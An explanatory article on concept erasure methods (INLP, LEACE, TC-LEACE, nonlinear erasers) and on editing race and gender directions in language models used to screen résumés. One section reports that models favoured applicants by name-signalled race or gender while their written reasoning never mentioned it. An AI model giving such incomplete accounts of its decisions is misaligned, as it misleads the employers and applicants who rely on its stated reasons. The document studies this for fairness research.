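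The orthogonal projection sends each point to the nearest point on its target line, but it still changes the data more than LEACE does because LEACE uses a different target line. Any edit that erases the concept here must collapse the horizontal direction, so both edits move points horizontally. The orthogonal projection moves them to the vertical axis, while LEACE moves them to the slanted line x₁ = x₂/2, which is closer to the data because the two coordinates are correlated. LEACE's projection is called oblique because it moves points to its target line at an angle other than 90 degrees.

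The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so any information it carries about the first coordinate is safe to keep. The best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂ is x₂/2, and LEACE replaces x₁ with that prediction. In general, LEACE subtracts from each coordinate the part that the best linear prediction of the label accounts for. Belrose and colleagues proved that the result is optimal for ordinary squared distance and for any squared distance that weights or mixes the coordinates differently.

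Oblique projections can make individual activations longer, as when LEACE sends (0, 2) to (1, 2), whereas an orthogonal projection of centred data never does. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE throughout whole models, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was NaN (not a number). They now check whether the edit would raise the total variance and, if so, blend it with an orthogonal projection. The blend still erases the concept because both projections send d to zero, so any mixture of them does too.

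### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can recover a concept that was erased at an earlier one. Suppose that after an edit, half of group A has a value of 1 on some coordinate and the other half has −1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both groups average 0. If the next layer computes the absolute value, everyone in group A has 1 and everyone in group B still has 0, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly.

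Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. It takes a large sample of labelled text and works upwards through the model:

1. Compute the activations that enter the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to these activations and their labels.
3. Apply the edit to the activations.
4. Run the edited activations through the layer to get the input to the next one, and repeat from step 2.

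The order matters because each edit changes what all later layers receive. Part of the difference between the groups at layer 10, for example, may come from the difference at layer 9. Once layer 9 is scrubbed, the difference that remains at layer 10 can have a different size and direction. If all the erasers were fitted to activations from a single run of the unedited model and then switched on together, the one at layer 10 could remove the wrong direction and leave the concept readable.

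LEACE is practical for scrubbing a concept from every layer because it needs only averages and covariances, which a program can update batch by batch without keeping the activations. Fitting the layers in order, however, requires either storing the edited activations, which took up to 500 gigabytes in Belrose and colleagues' experiments, or recomputing them for every layer, which makes the computation grow with the square of the number of layers. INLP is unsuitable because it removes so many dimensions at each layer that, according to Belrose and colleagues, the model's output becomes gibberish. They used scrubbing to test how much language models rely on parts of speech.

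### What happens to related information

Even the smallest possible edit can remove something useful. Suppose the model in the worked example has to predict a competence score that has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with each coordinate. Before erasure, a linear predictor can account for two thirds of the score's variance. After erasure, only the information in x₂ is left, and it accounts for half.

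Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use this kind of loss to measure how much two concepts overlap. They erase one concept with LEACE and calculate the share of the other's readability that disappears, which is a quarter in the example. They also trained transformations to separate the unwanted concept from the task before erasing it. This raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points compared with erasure alone, while a similar amount of the unwanted concept remained readable.

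*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) modifies LEACE. Its method, SPLINCE (first called SPLICE), also requires the edit to leave the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. It makes the smallest change that meets both this requirement and LEACE's. In the example, the covariance with competence is the vector (1, 1). LEACE turns it into (0.5, 1), while SPLINCE preserves it by sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). SPLINCE's mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

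The change to the activations can become very large if the task and the concept lie in nearly the same direction. If the covariance with competence were (1, 0.1), SPLINCE would have to send (x₁, x₂) to (10x₂, x₂), for a mean squared change of 182. If it were (1, 0), no edit could satisfy both requirements. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort activations and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

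The choice between these erasers may not matter if someone trains a new linear classifier on the erased data. Orthogonal removal gives (0, x₂), LEACE gives (x₂/2, x₂) and SPLINCE gives (x₂, x₂). All three contain only x₂, so the classifier can extract the same information from each. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that all erasers that collapse the same directions lead to identical predictions if someone retrains the linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

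A language model that nobody retrains is different. Its later weights expect the original activations, so it may respond differently to (0, x₂) and (x₂, x₂). Holstege and colleagues tested this by erasing gender stereotypes at the last layer of three Llama models while trying to keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They gave each profession a stereotype score and a factual score, then estimated how much one extra point on each multiplied the odds that the model would continue with "he" instead of "she". A value of 1 means no influence. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

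| Edit | Effect of stereotype score | Effect of factual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Orthogonal removal | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three edits removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. Each edit collapsed the same direction, but their effects on factual gender varied fourfold. SPLINCE strengthened the model's use of factual gender well beyond its original level, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve behaviour. An experimenter who used only the orthogonal removal would see the model's use of factual gender drop and might conclude that it depends heavily on stereotypes, but much of the drop comes from the choice of eraser.

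### Ablation as a special case of LEACE

Many experiments on language models simply ablate the difference in means instead of using INLP or LEACE. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this edit, which they call steering in erasure mode, is a special case of LEACE.

The proof assumes that the activations have mean zero, that each coordinate has variance 1, and that no two coordinates are correlated. Then μ is zero and whitening changes nothing, so both μ and W drop out of the LEACE formula. The covariance between the activations and the label is p(1 − p)d, which points along u, the difference in means scaled to length one. The formula therefore reduces to ablation along u.

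Real activations rarely meet these conditions, but they are needed only to make the edit as small as possible. Ablating the difference in means makes the group averages equal whatever the covariance, as the orthogonal removal did in the worked example. Midpoint editing also makes them equal, because it uses the same matrix with a different constant. Ablating a linear probe's direction may leave them different, because it is only one round of INLP. If the model's answers don't change after that ablation, the model may still be using the concept through the remaining difference.

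Gaintseva and colleagues also add a strength, β:

h′ = h − β(h · u)u

This multiplies the difference between the group averages by 1 − β. A strength β of 0.5 halves the difference, 1 removes it, and 2 reverses it, swapping the two groups. The same adjustment can be made to LEACE. The swap works in both directions, which can be unwanted. When the researchers used it to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator, requests for motorcycles produced horses. Their own method, MidSteer, changes the first concept into the second while leaving the second largely unchanged.

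All these edits are affine, so if one comes directly after a linear layer, engineers can build it into that layer's weights. The altered model behaves exactly as the original did under the edit, but needs no intervention while it runs. Like a fine-tuned model, it counts as a new model with its own dispositions.

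## What does linear erasure leave behind?

INLP and LEACE prevent only linear classifiers from recovering a concept, and only across a dataset as a whole. A language model's later layers are not linear, so they may still recover it. Gender may also remain recoverable within a single profession, and an employer worried about bias needs to know how a model treats women and men in the same profession as well as on average.

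### What a nonlinear classifier can still read

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, after which a linear classifier could predict a word's gender leaning no better than chance. A neural network with one hidden layer still predicted it correctly 85.0% of the time.

INLP had little effect on the results of Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test, but it did better on a clustering test of the same embeddings. When an algorithm sorted the words into two clusters without gender labels, the clusters' overlap with gender fell from 100% before INLP to 0.31% after it.

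The choice of nonlinear classifier matters too. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and it did no better than chance on the erased embeddings. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) repeated the experiment, and the same type of classifier was right 94.4% of the time, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that a concept has been erased.

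Labels can also miss some of what signals a group. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether an answer on the Stack Exchange websites is helpful. Erasing the directions that varied with the answer writer's profile text often reduced bias at least as much as erasing explicit labels such as gender or country. The profile text varied with many directions in the activations, whereas a two-valued label picks out only one.

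A nonlinear classifier can still recover gender after linear erasure. Suppose women's activations are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points are equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn that rule.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) used a layout like this to correct an assumption in earlier work, including Ravfogel's own. Researchers had argued that if a concept is guarded just before a model's last layer, the output can't reveal it, because that layer is linear. The 2022 paper proves a version of this for a choice between two outputs. A yes-or-no answer is a cut-off on one linear score, so anyone who guesses gender from the answer is in effect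 using a linear classifier. The proof assumes that the erasure has defeated every classifier that applies a cut-off to a linear score, which equal averages alone do not ensure.

The argument fails when there are more than two outputs. Take a classifier with four labels, one for each quadrant, whose weights are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). An activation at (1, 1) gets scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier picks the first label. Each score is a linear function of the activation, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step. The label identifies the quadrant, and gender can be inferred from the quadrant. A language model chooses each token from thousands of options, so erasing gender just before its last layer does not guarantee that its words carry no information about gender.

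### The Bias in Bios test

Erasure might still make decisions fairer, even if some information survives. The usual test uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of nearly 400,000 short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web in 2019. Each biography is labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. Researchers run the biographies through a model such as BERT, take an activation from its last layer, and train a linear classifier to predict the profession from it.

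They measure bias by the true-positive-rate gap. For surgeons, the true positive rate is the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons, and the gap is the difference between the rates for women and men:

gap = P(labelled surgeon | female surgeon) − P(labelled surgeon | male surgeon)

If the classifier recognises 60% of female surgeons and 80% of male ones, the gap is −0.2. To get one figure for all 28 professions, researchers square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root.

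The gap in favour of women tends to be larger in professions with a higher share of women. In the unedited BERT classifier of Ravfogel and colleagues, the correlation between the two was 0.883, and INLP lowered it to 0.470. In a version that used word vectors instead of BERT, INLP lowered the correlation to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had reported 0.71 after deleting names and pronouns from the text, so much else in a biography evidently indicates gender too.

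The table combines these results for BERT with those in *LEACE*, where Belrose and colleagues ran the same test.

| Edit | Profession accuracy | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (INLP experiment) | 80.9% | 0.184 |
| INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| None (LEACE experiment) | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, then refitting the profession classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two points. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the erased activations, the gap returned to about four fifths of its original size. The reduction before refitting shows how far the existing classifier depended on what LEACE removed. The gap after refitting matters more to anyone who plans to train on erased activations, because it shows how much bias a new classifier can learn from what remains.

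The improvement from INLP also varies between experiments. In the rerun by Iskander and colleagues, INLP reduced BERT's gap only from 0.156 to 0.135, and a neural network could still predict gender from the erased activations with 95.8% accuracy. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, INLP reduced the gap from 0.193 to 0.107. Iskander and colleagues proposed a nonlinear version of INLP, which trains a small neural network to predict gender, moves each activation to a point where the network gives both genders equal probability, and then repeats the process. On BERT, this lowered the gap to 0.099 and the accuracy of gender predictions to 69.7%, while profession accuracy fell by about one point.

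### Equal averages overall, unequal averages within a profession

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how a linear classifier trained on linearly guarded activations can still be biased. The explanation applies whenever the task and the erased concept are associated, as profession and gender are.

Suppose each person has two features. W is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and Z is 1 for women and 0 for men. (This W is not the whitening matrix in the LEACE formula.) Half the people are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The average (W, Z) is (0.8, 1) for women and (0.2, 0) for men, so the difference in means is (0.6, 1). An eraser that collapses this direction leaves only one score per person, W − 0.6Z.

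| Person | W | Z | W − 0.6Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other woman | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Other man | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average score is now 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for women and 0.2 for men, so the erasure has succeeded. But among nurses, women now score 0.4 and men score 1, although their scores on W alone were the same.

Real features are noisy, so suppose that W carries normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a classifier labels anyone above 0.5 a nurse. Before erasure, it correctly labels 84% of nurses of either gender. LEACE adds 0.3 to the score to keep the overall average unchanged, so the same classifier now labels anyone with W − 0.6Z above 0.2 a nurse. It correctly labels 95% of male nurses and 66% of female nurses, so erasing gender has created a gap of −0.29. Refitting the classifier would only move the cut-off,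 and no cut-off gives both groups the same rate.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Let β be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are, here 0.6. If β is not zero and the activations are linearly guarded for gender, then no linear score can meet both of these conditions:

1. Within each profession, women and men have the same average score.
2. Nurses and non-nurses have different average scores.

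To prove this, suppose a score meets the first condition, with an average of g₁ for nurses and g₀ for everyone else. Women's overall average is then 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀ and men's is 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀. The difference is 0.6(g₁ − g₀), or β(g₁ − g₀) in general. Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ = g₀ and the score has the same average for nurses and everyone else.

SPLINCE, the variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance with the task, has the same problem. Because it preserves the difference between nurses and non-nurses, women and men must differ within at least one of the two categories.

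Gender can also remain readable within professions for a simpler reason. With two groups, LEACE collapses only one direction. If women and men differ along one direction among nurses and along another among everyone else, at least one of these differences survives, even when β is zero. He et al. call the information that remains readable within a category conditional leakage. They tested images rather than biographies, so their theorem probably explains the gap that returned in Bias in Bios, but this has not been confirmed.

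### Chest X-rays and TC-LEACE

The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. The two are strongly associated, with a collapsed lung in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others.

He and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. After LEACE, the activations still contained information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, since a classifier could detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771. Across all patients, the best classifier they trained on the activations alone reached 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone.

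Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), computes the covariance between the activations and the concept separately within each category of the task, then makes the smallest affine edit that sets these covariances to zero. For two categories, this removes at most two directions. Fitting TC-LEACE requires labels for both the task and the concept, but applying it to new data requires no labels.

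In the nursing example, women and men in the same profession differ only in Z. TC-LEACE therefore removes the direction (0, 1) and turns (W, Z) into (W, 0.2 + 0.6W). The activations for male and female nurses both become (1, 0.8), and those for everyone else become (0, 0.2). The tradeoff is that the activations are no longer guarded overall. A linear classifier can still guess that a nurse is probably a woman, but the activations give it no clue to gender beyond profession.

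| AUROC on chest X-rays | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear classifier or neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear classifier had lost under LEACE, with roughly the same conditional leakage. LEACE had also made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one, just as it made female nurses harder to recognise in the example, but TC-LEACE avoided this disparity.

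Neither method stopped the neural network from recovering the erased information. The linear result for TC-LEACE is also above 0.5, partly because very few patients have a tube without a collapsed lung, so the eraser had only about 100 images of such patients from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

He and colleagues then tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage. TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated, and its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

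### When the probe removes the wrong direction

INLP can damage a classifier even when the task and the concept are not associated overall. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace the damage to the probe. They prove that a probe for gender may also use features of profession, even when the gender features alone would make it 100% accurate.

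The cause is that many classifiers look for the widest gap between two groups as well as for a correct boundary. Suppose the first coordinate is positive for nurses and negative for others, while the second is positive for women and negative for men. Four people have these activations:

| Person | Before INLP | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
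| Other woman | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Other man | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The second coordinate separates women from men perfectly, with a gap of 2 between the closest values. But a probe that weights both coordinates equally has a gap of about 2.83, so training a classifier to maximize the gap produces that probe instead. INLP then removes its direction, (1, 1). Before the removal, a profession classifier that uses only the first coordinate was right about everyone and did not use gender. Afterwards, it gives the female nurse and the man who is not a nurse the same score, 0, so the attempt to remove gender has made it unfair.

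Half the women and half the men in this example are nurses. The women's average activation is (0, 2) and the men's is (0, −2), so LEACE would remove only the second coordinate and would not harm the profession classifier. The problem comes from using the probe's direction. In the nursing example of He and colleagues, by contrast, the association between profession and gender causes problems for any eraser that equalises the overall averages.

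Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on real text. When they applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept, the classifiers either started using it or became less accurate at their main task. The damage was worse when the concept was more strongly associated with the main-task label. The tweet experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues show a similar pattern. When each sentiment class had equal numbers of tweets in African American English and Standard American English, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When the split was 80 to 20 in one class and 20 to 80 in the other, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%.

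Amnesic probing is a common way of testing what a model relies on. Researchers erase a concept and treat a drop in performance as evidence that the model was using it. Kumar and colleagues point out that INLP can cause a drop even in a model that never used the concept, which weakens the test. Belrose and colleagues repeated one such study, which erased parts of speech from BERT one layer at a time. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so an experimenter's conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech would depend on the eraser.

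The concept-scrubbing experiments included a random control. Before any edit, LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, had a prediction loss of 0.69 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace of equal size at every layer left the loss at 0.69, while scrubbing parts of speech with LEACE raised it to 1.73. SAL, an eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from guessing tokens by their frequency alone. The comparison with the random control is good evidence that the model relies on information about parts of speech. SAL probably has a much larger effect because it also destroys other information.

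### Nonlinear erasers and their cost

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) try to remove everything that any classifier could use to predict the label. Their method uses HSIC, which measures how strongly smooth functions of the activation and of the label vary together. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the label are statistically independent.

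Obliviator trains a series of small neural networks to transform the activations. Each network reduces the activations' statistical dependence on gender, measured by HSIC, while maintaining a high dependence on the original activations and, if labels are available, on profession. Between rounds, Obliviator rearranges the transformed activations so that the next network can more easily preserve information unrelated to gender. In tests on three datasets, the best earlier methods left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought them close to chance.

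Nonlinear erasure also removes information about the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports that when Obliviator lowers gender accuracy on BERT's representations of biographies to about 56%, close to chance, profession accuracy falls to about 61%. Without profession labels to guide the erasure, profession accuracy falls to about 56%.

Simai and colleagues reduced this drawback with an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each activation and a decoder reconstructs it. The decoder also receives the person's gender, so the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty based on HSIC discourages the encoder from including it. At the same level of gender accuracy, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74% without using profession labels. On activations from a small Llama model, profession accuracy was about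 81%, though gender could still be read 63% of the time.

Simai and colleagues prove that their method can erase a concept completely and preserve everything else, but only if the rest is independent of the concept. Profession is not independent of gender, so the proof does not cover Bias in Bios. They also warn that concept erasure does not guarantee fairness.

Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy only slightly on activations from the larger DeepSeek model when they supplied profession labels. They suggest that the loss of accuracy reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between the two. Activations that mix them less may well reduce the loss, but they can't always eliminate it. In the nursing example, predictions that are independent of gender must label the same share of women and men as nurses. Since the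 true shares are 80% and 20%, such predictions can be right at most 70% of the time. He and colleagues also prove that if activations are fully independent of gender but still carry information about an associated profession, they must carry some information about gender among people in the same profession.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to break the encryption to find it.

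Nonlinear erasers are also harder to use for studying a language model's own behaviour. The model's later layers can't use the new features that Obliviator produces, so researchers test those features by training new classifiers on them. Simai and colleagues' decoder can turn its compressed features back into activations that the model can use, but only if someone specifies which gender to restore.

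## Does editing race and gender directions change hiring decisions?

In most of the erasure experiments so far, researchers trained a new classifier on the edited activations. An employer who screens applicants with a language model relies on the model's own answers, so the edit has to work while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks tested such an edit on four open models in June 2025. The models' interview rates for Black and White applicants with identical résumés differed by up to 12 percentage points before the edit and were nearly equal after it.

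### Identical résumés, different names

The main test used about 110 real résumés from people in information technology. Each résumé appeared in four versions, with names and pronouns suggesting a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. The model had to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the applicant. Qualifications were identical across the four versions, so they can't explain a difference in interview rates between the groups.

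Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias:

1. A short reminder that discrimination is illegal.
2. A plea to ignore demographic characteristics, which forbade discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups.
3. A request to check the assessment for hidden assumptions.
4. A long statement of principle, which warned that favouring candidates by race in either direction replaces one bias with another.

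With these instructions and no other context, the average racial gap was at most 2 points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then named the employer as Meta and added text about company culture from its careers page. The average gap rose to almost 12 points in favour of Black applicants in Mistral Small 24B and to 10 in Gemma-3 12B. Even with the fourth instruction, which explicitly warned against this kind of favouritism, the gap in Mistral was 13 points.

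Commercial models behaved similarly. With the Meta text, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black applicants by 7 to 9 points when the models answered only yes or no. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first reduced the gaps to between 0 and 4 points. The gaps rose to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The tests with reasoning used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4, because the newer model rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule. Gaps between men and women were usually smaller and favoured women.

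The prompts were still not fully realistic. They described the employer at length but described the job only as a mid-level IT role, without listing its requirements. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a detailed job description is a crucial part of real screening.

### Reasoning that leaves out race

An employer may not be able to catch this bias by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a significant gap.

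They then tested Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before answering, under a looser rule with 20 interviews available for more than 200 applicants. It accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés, changing the applicant's name and pronoun flipped the decision, but the model never acknowledged either in its reasoning. In one case, it gave "Tamika Williams" an interview, citing her transferable government experience and strong leadership, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, because his background was mostly government and military.

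Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, repeated this behavioural part of the study on the same set of résumés, using seven models that wrote out their reasoning. They found gaps of 3 to 5 points, mostly unmentioned in that reasoning. Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names.

But some models did mention demographics. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded any gap where the model cited the attribute in more than 30% of the flipped decisions, which removed many of the race and gender results. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Models therefore differ in how much they leave out of their reasoning. The study supports the finding about behaviour but doesn't test the edit, because Arcuschin and colleagues did not edit any activations.

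### Moving every activation to the midpoint

To find a race direction, Karvonen and Marks used a synthetic set of short decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023. At each layer, the procedure is:

1. Average the activations over all tokens, separately for scenarios with White and with Black applicants.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate of the result by that coordinate's standard deviation. Scale this to length one to get the direction u.
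3. When the model reads a real résumé, move every token's projection on u to the midpoint between the two groups.

The gender direction comes from the same steps, and the model runs with both corrections at once.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a few highly variable coordinates from dominating the direction, and it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. But it also means the edit does not guarantee linear guardedness. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The scaled difference is (2, 1), so u is about (0.89, 0.45). Moving everyone to the midpoint along u reduces the distance between the averages from 2.83 to 0.89. A new linear classifier could still use the remaining difference of (−0.4, 0.8). If the hiring gap disappears anyway, the model was making little use of the remaining group difference.

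### Interview rates before and after

These are the interview rates for the Meta prompts, averaged over the four instructions, with the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.1 |
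| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.1 |

The edit also worked when the prompt named General Motors as the employer and limited selection to the top 10%. Across all tests, the average gap for race or gender stayed below 2.5 points and was usually below 1.

Averaging over the instructions hides some larger gaps. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under the third instruction and men by 3.2 under the fourth, and these gaps nearly cancel in the average. With 222 applicants in each group, 5.4 points is 12 decisions, so chance may account for part of it. But an employer would normally use a single prompt and get the gap for that prompt.

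The models in the table reached equality in different ways. In Mistral, Black applicants lost their advantage and both groups ended up close to the old rate for White applicants. In Gemma-3 12B, both groups ended up well above the old rate for Black applicants. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but removing a group difference would not by itself raise both groups above the old rate of the favoured group. Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate also rose by 15 points in the General Motors test, so the edit evidently made the model more lenient as well as more even-handed. This may be because the edited directions overlap with a general impression of the applicant, since Fuentes and Mueller found that steering along an expertise direction also shifts hiring rates.

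The Gemma-3 models were also the ones that plain ablation had disabled. Karvonen and Marks tentatively link this to the models' unusually large activations. With prompts that had produced no bias, the midpoint edit changed every model's overall acceptance rate by less than 2 points.

### From names to colleges

Even without a name, other details on a résumé may signal race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). All four models favoured the graduates of Howard and Morehouse, with average gaps of almost 8 points in Gemma-3 12B and Mistral.

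The edit reduced the average gap to about 2 points in Gemma-3 12B and 1 in Mistral, both now slightly favouring the mostly White colleges. The race direction did not come from college names, so this is good evidence that the models represent race similarly whether a name or a college signals it. A college can also signal prestige or region, but a direction that tracked only applicants' names should have had little effect on those signals.

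### The missing random control

Karvonen and Marks do not report a random control in the main text or the appendices. Without one, it is harder to tell whether the gap closed because the edit removed information about race or because any disturbance of that size would have closed it.

Fixing the projection on a single random direction would probably leave the racial difference nearly intact, because in a space with thousands of dimensions that direction is almost at right angles to the race direction. General damage is also unlikely to explain the results for Gemma-2 and Mistral, which kept their MMLU scores and still accepted some applicants and rejected others. A random-direction control would be most useful for Gemma-3 12B, where the edit clearly had other effects.

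A damaged model can look fair because it gives every applicant the same answer. This happened in Nguyen and Tan's April 2025 experiments on Gemma 2B, where the model rejected everyone under a random control. The unedited model favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones in both admissions and hiring, whereas Karvonen and Marks found a bias in favour of Black applicants in larger models. Instructions not to discriminate sometimes increased the bias, and one simple request more than doubled it in hiring.

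Nguyen and Tan measured bias by giving the model the same qualifications with names from each of four races and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions. The score is 0 if all four decisions always agree and 50 if the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two. They searched for a 500-dimensional race subspace within the model's 2,048 dimensions and edited it at one layer, on the last token of the prompt. One edit replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races, and another removed the subspace.

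| Edit to Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55% | 8.55 | 64% |
| Average within the race subspace | 5.75 | 60% | 5.31 | 67% |
| Remove the race subspace | 2.60 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Remove a random subspace of equal size | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

In admissions, removing the race subspace left a working model and removing a random one did not, so the choice of subspace mattered. In hiring, both removals broke the model. Averaging was the most reliable edit and cut the bias by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, but Nguyen and Tan did not try averaging within a random subspace. They compared it with averaging the whole layer, which more than tripled the bias in hiring.

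Their search selected the subspace for its effect on decisions, which also makes the evidence harder to interpret. An optimiser with 500 dimensions to choose from may find a subspace that controls the answer but has little to do with how the model normally represents race. Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from group labels, without using the model's decisions, so the effect on hiring was a real test of those directions.

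### Poor transfer between prompts

The race subspace that Nguyen and Tan found for admissions did not transfer well. In hiring prompts, averaging within it lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67, but removing a random subspace also lowered the score to 3.95. When they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, averaging within the subspace worked about as well as averaging the whole layer. In a second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, the method reduced bias by about a third in admissions but failed in hiring.

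Partly because of these failures, Karvonen and Marks took their directions from synthetic scenarios to test whether an edit could transfer to real résumés, and theirs did. The two studies differ in model size, the number of dimensions edited, and the layers and tokens edited, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these explains the different results.

Other edits to demographic information have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It used directions called features, which came from a method that breaks activations down into millions of recurring components without using labels. Researchers added different amounts of 29 features related to social bias and politics and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Moderate steering had little effect on general ability, but stronger steering sharply reduced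 it.

Within the moderate steering range, turning up a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, though the feature was not necessarily active in text about age. A feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17%. Anthropic concluded that the texts where a feature is active do not reliably predict the effects of steering with it. The tests involved no hiring decisions, but the same problem applies there, because a direction that responds to race may also affect other judgements.

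Later work with individual features found similar side effects. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that ablating features linking names to race cut a measure of race bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. It also reports that selecting features another way could increase race bias by more than 95%. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) concludes that such features may help identify a model's reliance on race, but that steering with them was only marginally useful for reducing bias in realistic tasks.

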